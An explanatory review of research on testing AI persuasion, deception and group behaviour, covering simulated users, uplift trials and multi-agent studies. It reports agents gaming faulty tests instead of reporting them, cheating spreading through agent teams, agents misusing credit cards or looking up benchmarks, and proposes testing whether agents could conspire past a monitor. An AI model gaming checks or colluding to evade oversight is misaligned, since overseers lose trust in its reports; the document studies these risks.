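Language models are not yet good at simulating how people respond to persuasion. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used posts from a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and publicly credit any reply that changes their mind. Eight models played the original poster and judged each reply in 3,016 pairs, where one reply had changed the poster's mind and the other hadn't. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. People were more likely to credit replies that brought in new material, while the models favored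 replies that stayed close to the original post.

Some of this error is probably unavoidable, because a person might also struggle to predict what will sway a stranger. But the models agreed with one another considerably more than with the real posters, so a tester can't remove the error by averaging over several simulated people.

A bad simulation can also rank persuaders wrongly. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) compared five recent models with a simple program that only repeated that a statement was true, or that it was false. The program came second out of six when an ordinary language model played the listener, but last when the listener kept an explicit network of related beliefs and updated them step by step. The second kind of listener looks much more sensible, but the main evidence that it resembles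 people is a score from another language model.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated customers with 451 real people on 165 customer service tasks. The best simulation scored 76.0 out of 100 for resemblance to real customers, while separate groups of real people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The simulated customers were too cooperative and volunteered information too early, which made the agents being tested look more successful than they were. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer, and that the simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American and Indian English.

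Simulated people who cooperate too much would probably distort a manipulation test more than a customer service test, because a customer wants the agent to succeed, while the target of a fraud has reason to resist. Testers may still be able to use simulated people to discard weak prompts before a trial with real participants, as long as they don't base any safety decision on the simulated scores.

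### Does skill in a game carry over?

No published study appears to show that a model's results in Diplomacy or Among Us predict how well it would bargain with a real company or deceive a real official. To test this, researchers would have to score a range of models in one of these games, give the same models a social task with real people outside the game, and fit the relationship between the two on some of the models to see whether it predicts the task results of the rest. The game scores would also have to predict those results better than academic benchmark scores do, or the game would add nothing. Ideally, the researchers would then train a model to play better and check whether its results outside the game also improved, because both might otherwise be rising with general ability.

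This validation would cost far more than the game. By a standard approximation, detecting a true correlation of 0.5 with 80% power takes about 29 models, and each would need its own trial with people. At 400 people per model, that is 11,600 participants. Detecting a correlation of 0.8 would take only about ten models. Companies could share the cost, but they would have to recheck the correlation as training methods changed.

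They would also have to decide how accurate a prediction needs to be. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* says a proxy task should explain a quarter of the variation in similar tasks, but its appendix recommends a minimum correlation of only 0.25, which would explain about 6%. Results can fail to carry over even between closely related outcomes. For example, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a model's effect on opinions barely predicted its effect on petition signatures.

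### Harm, hazards and suspicious models

Experimenters can't ethically cause large losses. Even with small stakes, Akbulut and colleagues worked under an ethics committee chaired by independent academics, and had participants watch a debriefing video and pass a quiz about it. The researchers treat a small apparent harm as a sign that a larger one is possible. The weakness of this inference is that people guard £10,000 much more carefully than £1.

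Tests could be more realistic if an organization consented to them. Many companies already send their own staff fake phishing emails. A company could also let testers check whether a model can persuade its finance department to approve a fraudulent payment, with the account blocked so that no money moves. The staff would believe the stakes were real, although the company would have to consider how they would feel afterward. Developers already test for biological weapons skill under an even stricter limit, since nobody can release a pathogen to check a score.

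Drawing out a model's full ability to deceive can itself be dangerous. If prompting isn't enough, testers may have to train the model to lie well, and someone could then steal it from the company's computers. The model might also start to lie in other tasks. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites several studies in which models that learned to cheat on some tasks went on to cheat on unrelated ones. Moore and colleagues warn that a faithful simulation of a listener could help someone develop more effective manipulation. Testers can reduce these risks by relying on prompts, training only small models or deleting the trained version afterward, but a low score is less reassuring when elicitation is weaker.

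Technical and social results are both less reliable when a model notices it is being tested, but the expensive social tests, which use real people, are probably harder to recognize. A model can easily tell that a board game or an implausibly patient customer is artificial, while a conversation with a real person looks much more like ordinary use.

### Uplift trials

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes that an uplift trial should have at least three conditions: people working without AI, the model working alone, and people working with the model. For negotiation, some novices could bargain using only a search engine, the model could bargain alone, and other novices could bargain with the model's advice. If the model did as well alone as the novices it advised, those novices were probably only passing on its messages.

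The paper measures uplift as a ratio

*U* = (performance with AI) / (performance without AI)

Uplift expressed as a ratio is easy to compare across tasks, but it can mislead when the outcome is a count of victims. If a fraudster's success rate rises from 1% to 5%, the uplift is 5 and there are four more victims per hundred attempts. If it rises from 40% to 80%, the uplift is only 2, but there are 40 more victims per hundred attempts. Trials of social ability should therefore report the difference in success rates as well as the ratio.

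The paper also argues that missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, so trials should have 95% power rather than the usual 80%. In the persuasion example, that would raise the number of people per group from 1,090 to about 1,805. A developer that wants to call a model safe should have to show that any uplift falls within limits it set in advance, because a result of "no significant difference" may only mean that the trial was too small.

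Many weapons trials were very small. The paper lists nine public results from trials of harmful uplift, all on weapons or hacking. Four don't give a sample size, and the largest of the others had 100 participants, with 25 in each condition. A trial with groups of 25 has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is 0.79 standard deviations or more, which is about 20 points on the persuasion scale. Developers have accepted far noisier evidence on weapons than researchers already have on persuasion, so noise can't be the main reason to test for weapons and not persuasion.

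Larger trials would still have practical problems. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting weapons evaluations, warns that people in the control group may use AI at home, see AI output in search results, or hear about the task from other participants. Any of these would make a model look less helpful than it is. A negotiation trial would be especially vulnerable to outside AI use, since anyone can paste an offer into a chatbot.

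*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), by contrast, concludes from a trial run with volunteers that it makes little sense to seek a sample large enough for statistical power, and that a trial should aim for a detailed description of how AI changes what people do. That approach would suit a first study of AI-assisted fraud, when nobody yet knows which steps the model makes easier. It is less suited to deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, which the developer eventually has to do.

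*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests saving money by predicting uplift from benchmark scores and running human trials only as spot checks or when the prediction looks worrying. Nine inconsistent results are too few to fit a good formula for predicting uplift, and none of them involves a social task. Someone would have to run many social trials before developers could start skipping them.

### Whole tasks and monitoring

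Testers could give a model a complete task instead of scoring persuasion, planning and deception separately. They might build a mock company, hire six people to staff it for a week, and see whether the model can get a false invoice paid while the staff watch for fraud. As with thresholds for whole cyberattacks, testers would not have to combine separate scores, and a model could make up for weak hacking by lying well to the staff.

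At $300 per person per day, each five-day attempt would cost $9,000 in wages, and 30 attempts would cost $270,000. If the model succeeded in half of them, the margin of error would be about 18 percentage points. That is too imprecise to rank similar models, but enough to distinguish a model that almost never succeeds from one that often does. The testers would need to read the records as well as count the successes. Kapoor and Stroebl found agents that searched online for a benchmark instead of solving its task, and others that misused credit cards while booking flights.

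Monitoring after release adds little cost per conversation, but it is better at catching misuse than at measuring capability. It has no control group, and a developer usually sees only the chat, not whether the target of a scam later sent money.

### Groups of agents

Some social tests don't need real or simulated human participants. Companies increasingly have AI agents work together, and a test can use the same models that would work together in practice. Two studies from November 2026 found that agents in groups behaved in ways that tests of a single agent had missed.

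Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so that every correct program failed it. The rules forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test and required agents to report the problem instead. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of each other's work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work.

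An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted the cheat.

Not all of this was social influence. When Vaid told lone agents only that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. A teammate's cheat also showed agents how to pass the test, so some may have copied the method rather than followed the group. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, all the tasks were programming problems, and about 80% of the agents ran on one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

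Groups can also fail without anyone setting a bad example. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. One task was to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The agents couldn't meet both goals, so their software showed which one they had put first.

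| Model | Sepsis cases caught: team compared with single agent (points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | About −5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About −1 |

On the first task, teams of Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, did worst compared with a single agent. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between team and single agent, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore couldn't have predicted a team's behavior from a single agent's, or from the same team's behavior on another task.

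Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member assumes a problem is someone else's job. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, notice that it was missing sick patients, or try to fix it. On the sepsis task, these three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, but they explained the news results less well. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements.

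Both studies measure propensity, so neither is a dangerous capability evaluation. Capability may also change when agents work in groups. Srinivasan and colleagues cite earlier work in which teams of agents exploited previously unknown software flaws substantially more often than single agents did. Neither of the two studies tested whether agents told to conspire could recruit others, keep a shared secret and get past a monitor. Testers could run that experiment with the same kind of software and no human participants.
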